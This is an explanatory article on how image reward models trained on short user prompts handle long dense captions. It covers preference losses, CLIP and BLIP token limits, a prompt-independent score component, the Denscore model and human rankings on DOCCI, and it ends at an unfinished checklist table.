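# Do image reward models trained on short prompts still work on long, detailed captions?

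## Image reward models and the prompts they were trained on

A text-to-image generator makes an image from a written prompt. Many generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over a few dozen steps, guided by the prompt at each step. Different starting noise gives quite different pictures for the same prompt. An image reward model takes a picture together with its prompt and returns one number, a prediction of how people would rank that picture against others made from the same prompt. Developers use this number to compare generators and to pick the best of many pictures. They also use it for reward tuning, which means training a generator further so that its pictures score higher.

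ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2, three widely used reward models from 2023, were trained on people's choices between images generated from short user prompts. These prompts were phrases or lists of keywords, usually under about 30 words. Generators now receive whole paragraphs as well. *LongT2IBench* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports rising demand for images from long prompts and calls the performance of existing metrics on such prompts "largely unexplored". The concern is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

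### From choices to a score

The training data contain no absolute marks. Each record consists of a prompt, two pictures made from it, and a note of which one a person preferred. The reward model computes a score for each picture, r₁ for the preferred one and r₂ for the rejected one. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of the choice depends only on the difference between the scores. Saeidi, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Caption Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models*, set it out in a form equivalent to this:

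P = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, which comes to the same thing as minimising the preference loss:

loss = −log P = log(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

Suppose the model gives the preferred picture a score of 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, P is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were swapped, P would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Equal scores give a P of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. The slope of the loss with respect to the difference has size 1 − P, so training adjusts the model's parameters a little more than twice as strongly for the wrong ordering in this example as for the right one.

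*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind PickScore, instead writes the loss as a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind HPSv2, does the same. The supplement to *HPSv3*, a successor to HPSv2, derives the expression above from this form. PickScore's version also handles ties by setting the target to 50–50, so the loss is lowest when both pictures get the same score.

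The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing. Both pictures in a pair share a prompt, so training doesn't determine how scores for one prompt should compare with scores for another. For example, subtracting ten points from the score of every picture made from a paragraph-long prompt, while leaving scores for short prompts alone, would not increase the model's loss.

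The formula also doesn't record why a person chose one picture over another. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) told annotators for *ImageReward* that for most tasks fidelity (a realistic, well-formed picture) and harmlessness matter more than the match with the text. Annotators for HPSv3 had instructions not to judge by text match alone. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often favours the more attractive picture, "at times, at the cost of faithfulness to the prompt". Saeidi and colleagues compared preferred and rejected pictures in Pick-a-Pic v2, an enlarged version of PickScore's dataset, using CLIP, a model that scores the match between an image and a text by the similarity of their vectors. The scores of the two groups overlapped substantially. This suggests that a reward model could learn a good deal from these data without learning to check a text closely, though CLIP is too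 coarse to prove that text match played no part in the choices. An alignment score, by contrast, measures only how much of what the prompt says appears in the image.

### Measuring agreement with people

Pairwise accuracy is the share of image pairs in which a metric gives the higher score to the image that people picked. Random guessing would get 50%. Xu and colleagues report 65.14% for ImageReward on 6,399 comparisons from 466 prompts held out of training. Human annotators agreed with each other about as often: on a smaller set of 778 pairs, two annotators made the same choice 65.3% of the time.

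Accuracies from different papers are not always directly comparable. Kirstain and colleagues count ties, and give half a point when either the user's label or the prediction is a tie but not both. Under this rule, random guessing scores 56.8%, human annotators 68.0% and PickScore 70.5%. The annotators had not written the prompts and did not know what the users had in mind, which is why a model could beat them.

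Pairwise accuracy also depends on how the pairs were made. On HPSv2's own test set, Wu and colleagues found that an aesthetics predictor, which takes no prompt as input, picked the preferred image in 76.8% of pairs, compared with 74.0% for ImageReward and 83.3% for HPSv2. That test set pairs images from strong generators with images from weak ones, so the preferred image can often be identified without the prompt. On Pick-a-Pic, an aesthetics predictor of the same kind did no better than random guessing. High pairwise accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a reward model uses the prompt, and even weaker evidence that it uses the whole prompt.

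Rank correlation compares two orderings instead of single choices. Spearman's coefficient (SRCC) runs from −1 through 0, for no relation, to 1 for identical orderings. For n items without ties it is

SRCC = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Xu and colleagues had people rank six generators and then ranked the same six by CLIP score. The generators that people placed first to sixth came second, fourth, third, first, fifth and sixth by CLIP. The squared differences add up to 14, and the coefficient is 1 − 84/210 = 0.60. ImageReward reproduced the human order exactly, for a coefficient of 1.00.

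That perfect result came from prompts written by real users. When Xu and colleagues computed ImageReward scores for the same six generators on captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with one-sentence descriptions, the agreement with the human ranking fell to 0.77. People had judged pictures made from user prompts, so part of the drop may reflect a real difference in how well the generators handle captions. With only six generators, a couple of swaps in the ranking also change the coefficient a lot. The ranking uses averages over many pictures, which lets some errors cancel out, but reward tuning relies on the scores of individual pictures, where they can't.

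### The prompts behind ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2

ImageReward's prompts come from DiffusionDB, a collection of 1.8 million distinct prompts that Wang, Montoya and colleagues (2022) gathered from the public chat server of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The most common prompt lengths are around 6 to 12 tokens. A token is a word or word piece, and an English word averages about 1.3 tokens. The distribution has a long tail, and *PromptMap* (2025) reports a mean of 38.0 tokens, or roughly 29 words, with a standard deviation of 22.3. Lengths also spike at 75 tokens, where Stable Diffusion cut prompts off. Xu and colleagues selected 10,000 of these prompts for variety and obtained valid annotations for 8,878. Annotators ranked between four and nine pictures per prompt, which yielded 136,892 pairs.

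Many DiffusionDB prompts are lists of short phrases. One that Wu and colleagues reproduce opens with "queen goddess isis, high fantasy, by john berkey, by peter mohrbacher" and continues with "renaissance oil painting, realism, master study, hyper-realist". Three of its eighteen words name something to depict, and the rest concern genre, style or the artists to imitate. About 15% of the prompts in DiffusionDB name the illustrator Greg Rutkowski, and 28.5% contain "artstation", a website for artists' portfolios.

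Kirstain and colleagues built a web application to collect PickScore's training data. A user typed a prompt, saw two pictures, and chose one or declared a tie. The application then replaced the rejected picture with a new one and asked again, until the user changed the prompt. The training set contains 583,747 such judgements from 4,375 people, but only 37,523 prompts. According to Wu and colleagues, 34.9% of the examples use prompts that appear more than 50 times. Kirstain and colleagues gave frequent prompts less weight in training to offset this. The dataset's main strength is that the choices come from the people who wanted the pictures, but those choices can also reflect wishes that the users never typed.

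Wu and colleagues considered the keyword style a defect because style words often contradict one another (a Renaissance oil painting that is also hyper-realist), confuse annotators, and disadvantage generators whose training data lacked those words. For HPSv2, they had ChatGPT remove modifiers such as resolution, lighting, artists and platforms, and describe what was left in one succinct sentence. The Isis prompt became "The image depicts a regal depiction of the Egyptian goddess Isis." The training set has 107,515 groups of four pictures, each group ranked by one annotator, which gives 645,090 pairwise choices. About a quarter of the prompts (28,172) are COCO captions, and the rest are cleaned DiffusionDB prompts.

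These collections are still in use. *FestDPO* (2026), a method for tuning fast generators on preference data, uses Pick-a-Pic v2, which has 851,293 pairs from 58,960 prompts, and the HPSv2 prompts. Newer reward models are also trained on the older data. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) added prompts from users of the commercial generator Midjourney and captions that a vision-language model wrote for 57,759 photographs, but 720,000 of the 1.52 million pairs in its training mix (47%) come from the HPSv2, Pick-a-Pic and ImageReward datasets.

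### DOCCI and the mixture in DSG-1k

Dense captions, at the other end, are descriptions of several sentences that state objects, attributes, positions and counts. The most thorough collection for this question is *DOCCI* (Descriptions of Connected and Contrasting Images; Onoe, Rane and colleagues, 2024), which contains 14,847 descriptions. They average 135.9 words and 7.1 sentences, compared with 11.3 words for COCO captions.

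Jason Baldridge, who worked on the paper, took the photographs with his family, mostly in the United States. Many of the pictures are meant to be difficult for image generators, with objects to count, writing on walls, or a live cat in front of a television that shows a cat. Others come in groups of near-duplicates, such as different numbers of green apples on a table, so that a description has to be exact to identify one picture.

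Annotators wrote the descriptions in three stages. They first noted the key objects and their features in short phrases, then merged the notes into a draft, and finally added colours, textures and relationships. The descriptions were meant to be structured like a newspaper article, with the important information in the early sentences and secondary details later. Onoe and colleagues tested them by showing a description with five similar photographs to people, who picked the right one 97.1% of the time.

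A sample description covers a faded blue 1950s Chevrolet parked on dry grass. It mentions the rust in the crevices of the grille, the rough-cut brick holding the car in place, the slogan on the wall of a barber shop behind it, and a drawing of scissors facing a flag in a window. It ends with the camera's height. The text describes an existing photograph rather than requesting a picture, and its author had no reason to leave details for an image generator to fill in.

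Papers on long prompts also use DSG-1k, and it is easy to take the whole of it for a set of long descriptions. It is a mixture. Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, put together 1,060 prompts from ten sources to cover different skills and writing styles:

| Source | Kind of prompt | Number |
|---|---|---|
| TIFA160 | assorted | 160 |
| Stanford paragraphs | paragraph-type caption | 100 |
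| Localized Narratives | paragraph-type caption | 100 |
| DiffusionDB | prompt by a real user | 100 |
| Midjourney-prompts | prompt by a real user | 100 |
| CountBench | caption with a number of objects | 100 |
| VRD | list of relations between objects | 100 |
| PoseScript | description of a human pose | 100 |
| Whoops | scene that defies common sense | 100 |
| DrawText-Creative | request for written text in the image | 100 |

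Only 200 of the prompts (19%) come from paragraph-type sources, and another 200 are keyword prompts like those ImageReward was trained on. One of the Stanford paragraphs begins "There is a cat in the shelf", then describes "two small silver barbels" under the shelf, DVD players and a radio on it, and "a big bottle of white in a wooden case" beside it. A Midjourney prompt begins "furry caterpillar, pupa, screaming evil face, demon, fangs, red hands, horror" and ends with "wet, shiny, slimy" after several more adjectives.

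Even the paragraphs in DSG-1k are fairly short, and the one about the cat has 37 words. Onoe and colleagues report that the two collections they come from average 68.5 words (Stanford) and 41.0 words (Localized Narratives), half of DOCCI's average or less. An average over all of DSG-1k therefore mostly reflects performance on short prompts, and only the scores by source are relevant to dense captions.

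The benchmark also contributes a question checklist. A language model breaks each prompt into the smallest facts that can be checked against an image, and turns each fact into a yes-or-no question. "A blue motorcycle" becomes "Is there a motorcycle?" and "Is the motorcycle blue?" If there is no motorcycle, the second question no longer applies.

### Four changes at once

The Isis prompt and the Chevrolet description differ in at least four ways. If a reward model does worse on DOCCI, any of these differences could be the reason.

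Length is the easiest difference between prompts to measure. *OneIG-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for image generators, counts prompts under 30 words as short and those over 60 as long. The upper boundary reflects the 77-token limit of encoders such as CLIP, which is about 60 words. The average DOCCI description has more than 120 words.

Prompts of the same length can differ in style. Xu and colleagues found that many user prompts contain "function words", such as "8k" and "highly detailed", which describe nothing in the scene and serve only to improve the picture. Ratings for text match, fidelity and overall satisfaction generally rose with the share of such words. *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems* (2023) found a weak positive correlation, 0.197, between the length of user prompts and the ratings of the resulting images. Added style words may well explain some of that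 correlation. If so, length in the training data of a reward model trained on user prompts is mainly a sign of polish, whereas additional words in DOCCI add content. The change from training prompts to dense captions also differs among the three reward models. HPSv2 was trained on plain sentences, so dense captions differ from its training prompts mostly in length, while for ImageReward the grammar is new as well.

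The number of checkable facts grows faster than either of these would suggest. Using DSG's method, Onoe and colleagues counted an average of 17.7 objects per DOCCI description, 11.5 spatial relations, and 5.3 mentions each of colour and of state. Across all thirteen categories, the averages add up to about 49. This is an estimate, because a language model did the counting and included nested objects, such as the tyres of a car. Still, it is far more than in a prompt that gives a goddess and a list of painters. Two pictures may both satisfy a short prompt completely, so a judge picks between them by taste. When a caption contains 49 facts, both pictures will probably get some wrong, and the judge has to weigh a missing brick against a misspelt slogan. A reward model trained on choices of taste learns little about how to weigh such errors.

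Finally, the images these models were trained on differ from those made by newer generators. ImageReward's annotators compared pictures from the first version of Stable Diffusion, and HPSv2's training pictures come from four generators of 2022 and earlier, plus photographs. In the supplement to HPSv3, Ma and colleagues report that their architecture, trained on HPSv2's data alone, reached a pairwise accuracy of 82.3% on HPSv2's test set but 66.6% on their own, which includes pictures from much newer generators. The images don't explain all of this drop, because the newer test set also uses other prompts and its pairs seem harder in general. The model trained on the full mix of data also drops, from 85.4% to 76.9%.

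Some comparisons can separate the four. Yang and colleagues sampled prompts in five length bands, from 30–50 words to more than 110, and drew them from DiffusionDB, GPT-4 and DOCCI, so style can vary while length stays roughly fixed. For the opposite shift, *i1* (2026) reports that image generators trained only on long captions do poorly on short prompts. Short prompts contain fewer facts and fit into any encoder, so the difficulty of long text cannot explain that failure, and a mismatch with the training data is the more likely cause.

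## How a reward score is computed from a long caption

PickScore and HPSv2 are CLIP models that their developers trained further on people's choices, and they compute a score in the same way as CLIP. A tokenizer splits the caption into tokens and drops whatever doesn't fit into 77 positions. Markers for the start and end of the text take up two of these, which leaves 75 for the caption itself. A text encoder turns the tokens into a single vector (a list of numbers), and an image encoder turns the picture into another vector with the same number of entries. The program scales both vectors to length one, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. The result, the dot product, equals the cosine of the angle between the vectors: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles. A constant s, usually close to 100 in CLIP models, stretches the scale:

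score = s × (I · T)

Here, I is the image vector and T is the text vector. The software library PaddleNLP reproduces PickScore's example code, which follows these steps, including the cut at 77 tokens.

Small differences in angle can change the predicted preference a lot. If two pictures have cosines of 0.23 and 0.22 with a caption, their scores are 23 and 22, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives the first picture a 73% chance of being preferred. The formula does not include the caption's length. A three-word prompt and a paragraph each become a single unit vector, so all the details of the paragraph have to fit in a vector the same size as the one for three words.

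### What truncation removes

Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP Is Shortsighted*, counted an average of 141.5 tokens per DOCCI description with CLIP's own tokenizer. This is lower than the 177 or so expected for an average of 136 words at 1.3 tokens per word, probably because the vocabulary is plain. The 75 available positions hold 53% of an average description. The first two sentences take up 46.6 tokens and the remaining five average about 19 each, so the cut falls in the middle of the fourth sentence.

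The description of the Chevrolet is longer than most, at fourteen sentences, but it too is cut off in the fourth. If each word, digit and punctuation mark counts as one token, the text ends just before it mentions the rust on the grille. The text encoder also never receives the parts about the brick, the barber shop, its slogan, the scissors and the flag.

DOCCI's annotators put secondary details last, so truncation mostly removes those details and nearly always keeps the main subject. A score can therefore distinguish a picture of a car from a picture of a cat without reflecting whether the full caption includes a secondary detail such as the brick.

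Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, altered 22,000 captions averaging 150 words, for example by changing a red fence to a blue one, and compared each caption's CLIP similarity to the picture before and after the edit. In 43% of cases the edit was beyond CLIP's text length limit, so the similarity didn't change. Across all captions, the median similarity fell only from 0.303 to 0.294.

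Changing the picture instead of the caption can still change the score, because the image vector changes. If the truncated half of a caption mentions a red fence, a picture with a blue fence may score differently from one with a red fence. But the word "red" doesn't affect the score, so the difference could just as well favour the blue fence. Onoe and colleagues consider CLIPScore, a metric that uses plain CLIP similarity, unsuitable for long descriptions because of this truncation.

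Captions written by models exceed the limit just as reliably. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) checked samples of 100,000 captions each and found that about 100% of the long captions exceeded 77 tokens. Between 22% and 40% also exceeded the 248-token limit of *Long-CLIP* (2024), a version of CLIP for longer texts. Reward models built on larger language models accept even more text and are discussed later, under replacements for the reward.

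### ImageReward's limit of 35 tokens

Xu and colleagues built ImageReward on BLIP, another model for images and text. BLIP's text encoder combines the caption's tokens with features from different parts of the picture as it processes them. A small network, rather than a dot product, then turns the output at the first token into a single number. In principle, this design can compare words with parts of the picture more closely than a dot product of two separate vectors can.

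The text limit is much stricter, however. The model's released code, *ImageReward.py* (Xu, 2023), sets it at 35 tokens, including the markers. That is roughly a quarter of an average DOCCI description, or one and a half sentences. The Chevrolet description is cut off at about the dry grass. BLIP can take 512 tokens, so the limit is only a setting. Even some of ImageReward's training prompts were probably too long for it, since prompts in DiffusionDB average 38 tokens.

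The code also shrinks the picture until its shorter side is 224 pixels, then crops it to the central square, which removes a quarter of the width of a photograph in the common 4:3 format. An object at the edge can therefore have no effect on the score, even if the caption mentions it in the first sentence.

### Early tokens count for more

A detail within the limit may still have little influence. Lavoie and colleagues took the first two sentences of DOCCI descriptions, which fit easily, and put copies of "This is a photo." in front of them, which moved the informative text further back without changing it. All four models they tested, two versions of CLIP and two of its successor SigLIP, became worse at matching descriptions with photographs.

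Long-CLIP can take in most descriptions whole but shows the same tendency. Its success rate at finding the right DOCCI photograph fell by 9.7 percentage points when Lavoie and colleagues swapped the first and fourth sentences of the description, and by 17.1 points when they deleted the first. The average similarity between a photograph and its description was 0.320 for the opening sentence alone and 0.308 for the full text, so adding several correct sentences lowered the score slightly. *Enhancing Reward Models for High quality Image Generation Beyond Text Image Alignment* (2025) describes a related "scoring paradox" in PickScore and ImageReward, which is discussed below in the comparison of short and long prompts.

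Training on short texts can cause this weakness or make it worse. In *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions*, Ghazanfari, Tabrizian and colleagues (2026) trained BLIP's text encoder on different kinds of text for the same 500,000 images and left the image encoder unchanged. Before this training, the model picked the right DOCCI description for a photograph 49.5% of the time. Training on the images' original short captions lowered this to 40.4%, and training on one short caption per image generated by a vision-language model lowered it to 18.6%. Training on paragraphs raised it to 65.8%.

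Ghazanfari and colleagues then varied how much of each description the encoders received. Those trained on short captions stopped improving at 40 to 60 tokens, and two lost 5 to 10 points when given more. Those trained on paragraphs kept improving up to 128 tokens, the longest setting. None of these encoders is a reward model, but PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward were also fine-tuned on mostly short texts. Raising their token limit without retraining may therefore help little or even do harm.

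### The part of the score that ignores the prompt

So far the problem has been how much of the caption gets into the text vector. Liu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Long-Text Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, examined the vector itself as part of a method called LongAlign. They averaged the text vectors of a large set of prompts. If the vectors pointed in all directions equally, they would cancel out, but they share a direction. Scaling the average to length one gives a vector V, and any text vector then splits into two parts at right angles to each other:

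T = T⊥ + ηV, where η = T · V

The number η (eta) measures how far the text vector extends along the common direction, and T⊥ is the remainder specific to the prompt. Leaving out the constant s, the score splits in the same way:

I · T = I · T⊥ + η (I · V)

In the last term, η depends only on the text, and I · V depends only on the picture. As long as η is positive, this term ranks pictures in the same order for every prompt.

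Liu and colleagues found η above 0.4 for CLIP and above 0.6 for PickScore and their own reward model, Denscore. For a text vector of length one with an η of 0.6, the common part has length 0.6 and the specific part has length √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8, so the two are of similar size.

The bonus also depends on the picture, so a large η doesn't guarantee a large effect. I · V is close to zero in plain CLIP, so the common direction adds almost nothing to the score, but I · V is strongly positive in PickScore and Denscore. Liu and colleagues found that the pictures with the lowest I · V in all three models were dull, with large blank areas. The pictures with the highest I · V had no obvious common feature in CLIP, but in PickScore and Denscore they were detailed, well laid out and generally of higher quality.

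This fits the training data, in which people often chose the more attractive picture regardless of the prompt. Liu and colleagues call the common part "text-irrelevant", which is a little too strong for dense captions. A picture full of objects is more likely to contain the ones a long caption names, so a bonus for rich detail could sometimes favor the better match by accident, even though it can't distinguish the requested objects from others.

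### Finding one picture among 5,000

To test how much the common part interferes, Liu and colleagues used 5,000 images with long captions written by vision-language models. For each caption, they checked whether its own image scored highest of the 5,000. Guessing would succeed 0.02% of the time. They encoded each caption both as a single text cut off at 77 tokens and sentence by sentence, averaging the sentence vectors. The table shows the percentage of captions for which each model ranked the right image first.

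| Model | Full vector, first 77 tokens | Full vector, sentence average | Without common part, first 77 tokens | Without common part, sentence average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 86.1 | 80.4 | 85.8 | 85.1 |
| HPSv2 | 42.3 | 16.7 | 67.9 | 64.3 |
| PickScore | 54.0 | 31.8 | 67.6 | 64.0 |
| Denscore | 84.0 | 75.9 | 87.2 | 91.9 |

PickScore and HPSv2 both started from CLIP models like the one in the first row. PickScore finds the right image 32 points less often than that model, and HPSv2 44 points less often. Removing the common part restores 14 points for PickScore and 26 for HPSv2. The bonus evidently makes some attractive but unrelated images score higher than the right one.

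Removing the common part still leaves both models about 18 points short, so preference training must also have weakened the part of the vector specific to the prompt. The loss resembles what Ghazanfari and colleagues saw after training on short captions, but the two experiments differ too much to show that the cause is the same.

Averaging the sentence vectors covers the whole caption but makes PickScore and HPSv2 much worse. A possible explanation is that every sentence vector has a common part, about 0.6 long, that points in the same direction, so averaging keeps it in full. The specific parts point in different directions and partly cancel. If seven of them, each of length 0.8, were all at right angles, their average would have a length of only 0.8/√7, or about 0.30. The common part would then be twice as long as the specific part, whereas in a single sentence vector it is somewhat shorter.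 Real sentences about one picture overlap, so the shrinkage should be smaller. The table fits this explanation, because PickScore and HPSv2 lose less than four points from averaging once the common part is removed. *A Picture is Worth More Than 77 Text Tokens* (2023), a paper on descriptions of about 1,100 words, also cites work suggesting that averaging would be ineffective for texts of that length.

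Finding the right picture among 5,000 is in one respect easier than a reward model's usual task, because most of the others show something else entirely and the main subject is often enough to identify the match. A reward model usually has to compare pictures made from the same caption, which tend to share the subject and differ in the details. A model can therefore pass this test without using the caption's details, though failing it still suggests that the model uses the text poorly.

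### Training on sentences

Denscore is Liu and colleagues' attempt to make sentence averaging work by training for it. They split a long caption into K sentences, compute a score for each, and average them:

r = (I · T₁ + I · T₂ + … + I · T_K) / K

This average then replaces the single score in the preference loss. Individual sentences don't need labels because the loss compares only the two averages, and the model has to learn from many examples which sentences fit which pictures. The drawback is that every sentence score gets a gradient of the same size, (1 − P)/K. If one picture was preferred because of its sky, training still raises its score for the sentence about the lawn.

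The chosen version combines two losses. The first uses the sentences of the long caption, and only the parts of their vectors outside the common direction. The second is the ordinary loss on the original short prompt, with the full vector, so that training can continue to adjust the common direction to reflect general appeal.

With sentence averaging and without the common part, Denscore found the right image 91.9% of the time, against 85.1% for CLIP in the same setting. Denscore also gained more than PickScore from additional sentences. In another test, when Liu and colleagues raised the limit from four sentences to eight, Denscore's success rate rose from 83.1% to 89.9%, but PickScore's only from 60.2% to 63.5%. With a single sentence, Denscore was no better than CLIP. Part of Denscore's lead may come from familiarity, because the vision-language model LLaVA-Next wrote Denscore's training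 captions and many of the test captions.

Averaging the sentence scores also lets a picture's lead on one detail offset its deficit on another. One caption that Liu and colleagues print describes an ornate building at night, with a lawn and a path in front. Of two pictures scored against it, the second beat the first on the lawn and path, by 15.8 to 10.5. The first won by almost the same margin, 22.9 to 17.6, on a closing sentence about an "overall atmosphere" of grandeur and mystery. The two differences nearly cancel in the average, even though the closing sentence describes nothing that can be counted or located.

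### Old choices with new captions

Denscore's training pictures come from PickScore's dataset, whose users had typed short prompts. Liu and colleagues later added long captions from LLaVA-Next and kept the users' original choices between pairs of pictures, without having anyone compare the pictures again using the long captions.

What the model can learn from such labels depends on whether the caption describes the preferred picture or the rejected one, which the paper doesn't specify. If it describes the preferred picture, that picture will nearly always fit the caption better. The model then learns to match details with pictures, which is useful, but the human choice adds little. If it describes the rejected picture, the model is trained to give a lower score to the picture that fits better. Denscore is good at finding images, which makes the first case more likely, at least for most pairs.

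People's choices on short prompts don't show how they weigh mistakes in a long text, and the new captions don't add that information in either case. Denscore may therefore be good at detecting these mistakes without having learned how much they matter to people.

Reward models can also learn differences that nobody meant to teach them. Li and colleagues trained one to prefer captions written by people over a model's captions for the same pictures, and it learned to recognise human authorship. On a benchmark where models had written both answers, it agreed with the labels only 36% of the time, worse than chance.

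### A toy calculation: why omissions become cheap

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a score has two parts. A picture gets up to 10 points for text match, in proportion to the share of the caption's details it contains, plus some points for attractiveness. Picture A contains every detail, while Picture B lacks one but gets one more point for attractiveness.

B gains 1 point for attractiveness, however many details the prompt states. If the prompt states three details, the omission lowers B's score by 10/3, or 3.33 points. B then trails by 2.33 points, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a 9% chance of being preferred. If the caption states 49 details, the DOCCI average by Onoe and colleagues' count, the omission lowers B's score by only 0.20 points. B then leads by 0.80 points, and its chance of being preferred rises to 69%.

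Truncation changes the result again. Suppose that 26 of the 49 details come before the cut:

| Case | Cost of one omission | Omissions that one point of attractiveness outweighs |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompt, 3 details | 3.33 | 0 |
| Dense caption, all 49 details read | 0.20 | 4 |
| Dense caption, 26 details read, omission before the cut | 0.38 | 2 |
| Dense caption, 26 details read, omission after the cut | 0 | all 23 |

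When a reward model reads the whole caption, leaving a late detail out of the image lowers the score, but leaving out an early detail lowers it less than it would with a truncated caption. A longer text limit therefore solves only part of the problem if the score is still an average.

Denscore averages explicitly, but a single CLIP vector can have a similar effect. Suppose a caption's N details correspond to N directions at right angles, and the text vector weights them equally. A picture with all N details has a cosine of 1 with the text, while a picture missing one has a cosine of √((N − 1)/N). The missing detail therefore lowers the cosine by 0.18 when there are three details, but by only 0.01 when there are 49.

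Real encoders don't treat details equally. The main subject surely counts for more than a brick, and one glaring error might change the whole image vector. The calculation also assumes that the weight of attractiveness stays constant as captions get longer. In Liu and colleagues' formula, that weight is η, which can vary with the text, and they didn't report it separately for short and long captions.

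A reward model that scores captions instead of pictures provides some indirect evidence. Li and colleagues built one that averages over all the tokens of a caption, and tested it by inserting single errors into captions. The model scored the original above the faulty copy at least 93% of the time, but the difference in score was only 0.3 to 1.1 times the standard deviation among captions of the same picture. It failed to identify the most truthful of 16 ordinary captions.

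### What this predicts about human judgement

If the analysis is right, PickScore and HPSv2 should give the more attractive picture the higher score more often as captions get longer, especially when the other picture's advantage lies in details from the second half. Moving a detail from the end of a caption to the beginning should make the score drop more when the picture omits it, even though the request stays the same. Liu and colleagues also expected the common part to cause problems in reward tuning, and gave it less weight when they tuned a generator (results below).

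None of this shows that the scores disagree with people. Someone who compares two pictures against a paragraph may also forgive a missing brick, or stop checking after the fourth sentence. A reward model that lowers its score only slightly for omissions would then predict human choices accurately, even if it measured poorly how well a picture matches its caption. A generator that drops late details probably drops early ones too, so the first half of a caption could be enough to rank generators correctly on average. It is less likely to be enough to rank individual pictures, since one may get the car right and the barber shop wrong, and another the reverse.

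We can't tell from Liu and colleagues' experiments which of these possibilities is right, because they tested image search and used GPT-4o, not people, to compare generated pictures. It would be most informative to have people read the whole caption and then choose between two pictures, where the plainer one follows the caption more closely.

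## Human ratings on DOCCI and DSG-1k

The DOCCI dataset came out in April 2024 with a small human evaluation of image generators. Onoe and colleagues gave its descriptions to three generators: a version of Google's Imagen, OpenAI's DALL-E 3, and SDXL, a model from the Stable Diffusion family. People then ranked the three pictures for each of 100 descriptions, which the team had hand-picked to test known weaknesses of generators. Each ranking considered image quality and fit to the description together.

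The two automatic scores, CLIPScore and DSG's question checklist, cover 4,966 other descriptions. The vision-language model PaLI answered the checklist questions, and people also answered them for 100 of these descriptions.

| Pictures | Mean rank by people (1 is best) | CLIPScore | Checklist, answers by PaLI | Checklist, answers by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 1.42 | 80.1 | 76.3 | 85.6 |
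| Imagen | 1.84 | 81.2 | 69.2 | 77.3 |
| SDXL | 2.38 | 85.9 | 65.2 | 69.8 |
| Original photographs | – | 80.8 | 78.7 | 91.7 |

CLIPScore ranks the three generators in the reverse of the human order (a rank correlation of −1). The checklist gives the same order as the human ranking, no matter who answers its questions. Three generators can be ordered in only six ways, so each of these results had a one-in-six chance of occurring at random. DALL-E 3 ranks first in the human ranking and also when people answer the checklist, which covers only content, so its lead is probably not due to looks alone.

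PaLI's answers become less reliable as the pictures get better. Its scores are 4.6 points below human scores for SDXL, 9.3 for DALL-E 3 and 13.0 for the photographs. PaLI scores DALL-E 3 only 2.4 points below the photographs, while people score it 6.1 points below. These differences are approximate because the two columns use different samples, but they suggest that an automatic checklist could be poor at distinguishing good generators.

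### Does truncation explain the reversal?

Onoe and colleagues blame CLIP's text limit. One of their examples describes a statue of a tennis player whose raised hand is directly under the sun, as if the sun were the ball. DALL-E 3's image captured this idea, although it added two tennis balls and showed the wrong viewpoint, while Imagen's and SDXL's images missed it. If each word and punctuation mark counts as one token, CLIP's limit falls just before the sentence about the hand and the sun, so DALL-E 3's CLIPScore can't reflect its success on that detail.

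Truncation alone would make CLIPScore ignore late details, but it wouldn't put the worst generator first. The generators' own text limits may help explain that. SDXL accepts 77 tokens, Imagen 128 tokens and DALL-E 3 4,000 characters. SDXL can therefore use the whole picture for the same opening sentences that CLIP processes, while DALL-E 3 also includes details from text that CLIP doesn't receive. Human raters ranked generators with longer limits higher, so they may partly have been judging how much of the description each generator received.

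It is harder to explain why the original photographs have a CLIPScore five points below SDXL's, since they match the opening of each description as well as the rest. Part of the reason may again be that they show so much besides what the opening describes. CLIPScore may also favour Stable Diffusion models, which use CLIP text encoders to process their prompts. *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (Wiles, Zhang et al., 2024) found a similar pattern on mostly short prompts, where truncation hardly matters. CLIP ranked two of six pairs of generators in the opposite order to human raters, and both times it favoured a Stable Diffusion model. That is too few generators to show whether CLIP has this bias, but if it does, PickScore and HPSv2 could have inherited it, because they were fine-tuned from CLIP models.

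DALL-E 3 also worked from rewritten descriptions, so its pictures followed a somewhat different text from the one used for scoring. This may have lowered its CLIPScore.

Text limits don't explain all of the generators' mistakes either. Another description, of four toy horses on the side of a bathtub, gives their number in the first sentence, yet all three generators had trouble with the count. The last sentence, which says all the horses face right, is probably beyond the limits of both SDXL and Imagen, and only DALL-E 3 got the direction right. In the statue description, however, the sentence comparing the sun to a ball ends at about the 113th token by the same rough count, so Imagen may well have received it and still not followed it.

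CLIPScore is not an image reward model, so the reversal doesn't show how PickScore or HPSv2 would have ranked these generators. Both give attractive pictures higher scores, so if DALL-E 3's pictures were the most attractive, both models' rankings could have matched the human ranking even if they used no more of the description than CLIP does.

### How a checklist produces a score

In the DSG method of Cho and colleagues, each question covers a single fact, which can be an object, an attribute of an object, a relation between two objects, or a property of the whole picture, such as bright lighting. The language model that writes the questions also lists which of them depend on which others. A second model answers the questions from the picture. If the answer to a question is no, every question that depends on it also counts as no. The score is the share of questions that still count as yes.

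Take the prompt "a blue motorcycle parked by paint chipped doors", and suppose that the picture shows a blue bicycle in front of such doors. The answers could look like this:

| Question | Depends on | Answer | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
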